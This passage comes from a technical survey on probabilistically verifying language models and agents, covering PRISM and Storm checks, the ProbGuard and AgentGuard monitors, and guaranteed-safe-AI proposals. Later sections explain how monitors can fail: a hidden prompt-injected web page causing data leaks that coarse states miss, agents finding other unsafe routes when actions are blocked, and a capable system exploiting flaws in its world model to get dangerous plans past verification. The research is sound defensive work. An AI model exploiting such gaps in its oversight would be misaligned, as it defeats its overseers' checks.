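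| Share of data used for training | Test accuracy | Probability of a retained, valid plan | Pruned probability | Parts with a proven 90% chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 0.155 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 0.093 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 0.051 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 0.026 | 100% |

The test measures greedy decoding. With 15% of the data, the model already gets a perfect score, yet 9.3% of its probability lies outside the retained plans. A user who samples plans will therefore sometimes get an untested one.

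The pruned plans may be good, so the 9.3% is not an error rate. Spieker and colleagues attribute the remaining pruned probability in the best version to valid alternatives that are each very unlikely, but this can't be confirmed from the interval. Lowering the token threshold to 0.01% reduced that version's pruned probability only from 2.5% to 1.9%.

With 10% of the data or more, none of the retained plans is in the wrong order, so the last column rises because the model concentrates more probability on the plans that the program keeps. This rise may be a poor measure of how well the model has learned the order. The parts without a proof at 15% might all meet the requirement.

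The version trained on 1% of the data does put operations in the wrong order. Its most likely plan with such a mistake, which has a probability of 0.35%, starts with grinding, a finishing operation. Greedy decoding never produces this plan. The same tree can be used to calculate how much it helps to filter plans with the order check. If a random plan passes the check with probability p, at least one of ten passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. When the sampler favoured likely tokens more strongly than usual, ten draws almost always included a plan in the right order. They included the reference plan for only 56% of the parts, compared with 47% for greedy decoding, so the order check is a useful filter but a poor measure of whether a plan is the right one.

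### Molecules and longer texts

The second case study used a model with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, which writes molecules as strings of symbols. Chemistry software checked whether each completed string describes a possible molecule. The average tree had 13,150 states and took 485 seconds to extract and 43 seconds to check in PRISM, so the 200 prompts needed more than a day of computing.

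For 110 of the prompts, none of the retained strings was a valid molecule. For the other 90, completed strings accounted for 0.248 of the probability on average and valid ones for 0.084, so about two thirds of the completed probability went to impossible molecules. A test that only checks whether a string is complete would miss this. But three quarters of the probability never reached a completed string in the tree, and the completed strings are probably the shorter ones, so these figures do not measure how often the generator produces valid molecules overall.

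Longer texts make the interval useless. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, even the most likely text falls below the cut-off of 0.0001 after 88 tokens. Everything beyond that is pruned, so the interval for a text of 100 tokens is 0 to 1. Raising the limit of 20 tokens would not change this. Simulation avoids the problem. If 3,000 sampled answers to a prompt contain no violation, the probability of a violation is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

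Larger models have the same problem after even fewer tokens. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) analysed models with two to seven billion parameters over two to ten tokens. At each step they kept the most likely tokens until these covered a chosen share of the probability or reached a maximum number. With a share of 80%, as little as 33% of the probability (0.8^5) may be left after five tokens.

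In one test, the models continued the sentence "The player won because". For Mistral-7B, the probability of a male-leaning continuation within five tokens was 0.0365, and the probability of a female-leaning one was 0.0030. Building the tree of possible continuations took more than six hours, and checking it took about seven. These probabilities are exact for the part of the tree that was kept but are only lower bounds for the model, and the unexplored part could be large enough to reverse the comparison.

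They also hold for only one prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with each of four synonyms, "athlete" and "champ" gave a considerably higher probability of a male-leaning text than "contestant" and "jock". Nobody can check every possible input to a chatbot the way the developers of the manufacturing planner can for their system.

### Checking the decision instead of the text

If a language model's answer is used only to choose an action, the length of the text no longer matters. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state of an MDP in a prompt, ask the model for an action and extract it from the answer. With a fixed random seed, the model gives the same answer to the same prompt, so it acts as an ordinary policy, and Storm can check the resulting Markov chain as it does for other trained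 controllers.

The result applies only to the specific combination of model, prompt wording, seed and program that reads the answer, because changing any of these can change the policy. The language model also receives only the current state, with no record of earlier steps. The open models in these tests generally did worse than controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but they were small models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

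A language model can also write the whole policy in advance. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) compares the probabilities that such policies achieve with the best that any policy can achieve. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) reuse one policy on many similar problems, such as controlling a robot in buildings with different floor plans.

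The policies are short lists of rules. One rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to its goal, doesn't hit a wall and can't slip into the path of a moving obstacle. Before each run, PRISM checks the list on a model of the new building, using interval iteration to get valid bounds on the answer. The robot has to reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on each leg with probability at least 0.7. If no stored list passes, the language model writes a new one, using PRISM's results to see where each attempt fails.

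Rule lists written by the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on about 90% of new grid worlds. Policies trained by reinforcement learning passed on 77% of the random grids on average. With feedback from the model checker, the language model reached 91% on the random grids, compared with 77% for repeated fresh attempts without feedback. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing a new one took over 13 minutes, so the approach is worthwhile only if the system reuses its lists.

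The method was less successful on Pac-Man, where the probability of being caught had to stay at or below 0.56. No rule list passed on games of length 50 or 100. At length 50 the threshold was only 0.009 above the best achievable value, so a list had to play almost optimally to pass. But the system detected these failures, and by default it postpones a run when it has no verified list. The guarantee comes from PRISM and the model of the building, so an unreliable language model does not weaken it.

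Model checkers can also test what a language model says about a policy's environment. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, asked three models questions with exact answers, such as which action is best in a given state. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a medium-sized model passed 70%, and a one-billion-parameter model did worse than random guessing. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that an explanation of a controller's decision is true.

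### Learning a model of an agent from its runs

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web, editing files or controlling a robot. Researchers have no ready-made MDP of its behaviour, so they estimate one from recorded runs.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment of an agent's run by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and ProbGuard estimates the probability of moving from one state to another by counting transitions. In one example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 17%. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current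 state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The agent in the household tests used GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model:

| Response to a low safety probability | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

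Stopping the agent at the strictest setting prevents most unsafe behaviour but also most useful work. Warnings are the better compromise here, although one run in seven is still unsafe.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard warned before every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its seven warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of them came less than a second before the violation, which is hardly enough time to react.

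Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculate that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models and 530 to about 100,000 for the household ones. The results in the table show that the monitor can be useful, but with so few runs its probabilities carry no guarantee. Even an error of 0.1 is large for a safety monitor, since the true safety probability could be 0.8 when the computed one is 0.9, and the risk would then be twice as high as computed.

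With so few runs, the treatment of unseen events also matters. To avoid treating a rare event as impossible, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that the modeller considers possible. If a state has four possible successors and occurred ten times, a successor that never followed it still gets a probability of 1/14, or 7%. Part of the computed risk therefore comes from the added counts rather than from the agent's observed behaviour.

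*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates its model of the agent while the agent runs and periodically rechecks it with Storm. In the example, the agent repairs software. The model's states include "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and its actions are the agent's tools. The developer must define the states by hand. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, without error bounds or measurements of how accurate its predictions are.

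AgentGuard learns an MDP, so `Pmax` gives the best result that the agent could achieve with its tools. Suppose the agent searches the code 75% of the time, which leads to a repair in 20% of cases, and otherwise looks for similar functions, which leads to a repair in 60%. The maximum probability of a repair is 0.60, but an agent that keeps choosing at these rates succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30. To predict what the agent will do, AgentGuard has to include the observed frequencies of the agent's choices, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

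### When the safeguards themselves can fail

Other uncertain parts of an agent system are easier to isolate. A company might use two filters to stop an agent from sending personal data. As with the paired sensors in the earlier example, multiplying their error rates understates the risk if both tend to miss the same messages. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation that hold however such errors are correlated. In their tests on agents that use a command line or other tools, their method also gave a better trade-off between security and usefulness than earlier methods.

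Probabilistic work of this kind is still rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents and found only one with a probabilistic foundation, ProbGuard. The true number is somewhat higher, because a repeated search found ten earlier papers that the first had missed, including AgentGuard.

The review by Dantas and colleagues also shows why a low rate of unsafe actions is not enough. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the review gives most of the field's main claims its lowest certainty rating. Still, the result is a good reason to compute the probability that a run is both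 safe and successful, which a model checker can do, instead of counting blocked actions.

### What is a state of an agent?

An agent's state should contain everything that affects its next step, including the instructions, the conversation, the results of earlier tool calls and any notes from previous sessions. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) treats the whole history of the interaction as the state. The next step then depends only on the current state, but no state occurs twice in a run and few recur in different runs, so transition probabilities cannot be estimated by counting how often one state follows another. The tree of possible histories is also far larger than the trees for short texts.

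The tools also have states. The result of a command depends on the files on the computer, and the result of a purchase depends on what other people have bought. A history of only what the agent has seen may leave out such facts, and then a POMDP would be the more accurate model.

Coarse states make counting possible but lose information. Suppose that in one run out of ten an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, after which each email it sends leaks data with probability 0.5. In other runs it never leaks data. If the states record only that the agent is about to send an email, the learned probability of a leak is 0.05 each time. After a first leak, the true probability for the next email is 0.5, but the monitor still reports 0.05. As with the corridor's hidden wet floor, more runs would not correct this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error bounds for ProbGuard do not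 cover this case.

Adding the fact "has read an untrusted page" to the state would help, if someone thinks of it, but 20 such yes-or-no facts allow about a million states. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to guide the choice of abstraction and then learns an automaton of the agent's strategy. Developers can also test an abstraction by splitting the visits to a state according to what happened before. If visits that came after a leak lead to another leak much more often than visits that came after a harmless email, the state omits relevant information.

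A new version of the language model, a different system prompt or an additional tool can change all the probabilities. The developer then has to collect new runs, because the recorded ones no longer describe the agent.

### Guarantees from a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues make a much more ambitious proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). An AI system would come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which would require a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model. In the corridor these are the MDP, the PCTL requirement and the model checker. They argue that developers should have to provide such guarantees above some level of risk or capability, since society already demands high safety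 standards for critical infrastructure.

Verifying an AI system's plans before running them is attractive because nobody has to understand or trust the system itself. Arya and colleagues' robots already do this on a small scale, running a plan from an untrusted language model only if PRISM can verify it. A similar approach seems realistic for other tasks with well-understood physics and a clear definition of failure.

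The world model is the hardest component to extend. Even under a fixed rule list, the model for Pac-Man games of length 100 has 14.1 million reachable states. A general assistant affects people, companies and other software, and nobody knows how to bound the error of a model of all these. A small chance that the world model omits something important can easily outweigh a tiny computed risk, as in the earlier calculation with a failure probability of 10^-9.

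Specifications are hard to write correctly even for narrow tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated planning problems from ordinary language into a formal one, and only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. A verifier given a wrong translation will prove the wrong statement. Better language models may improve this accuracy, but someone still has to decide what counts as an acceptable effect on the world.

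A capable system may also find the errors in its world model. Suppose the model wrongly classifies one dangerous plan in a thousand as safe. The risk is small if the system proposes a single plan, but if it searches through 10,000 dangerous plans that would otherwise serve its goal well, about ten will pass, even though the verifier's proofs contain no mistakes. A more powerful search makes the problem worse. The proposal is therefore most convincing where engineers can test the world model thoroughly and the system can choose among only a few kinds of action.
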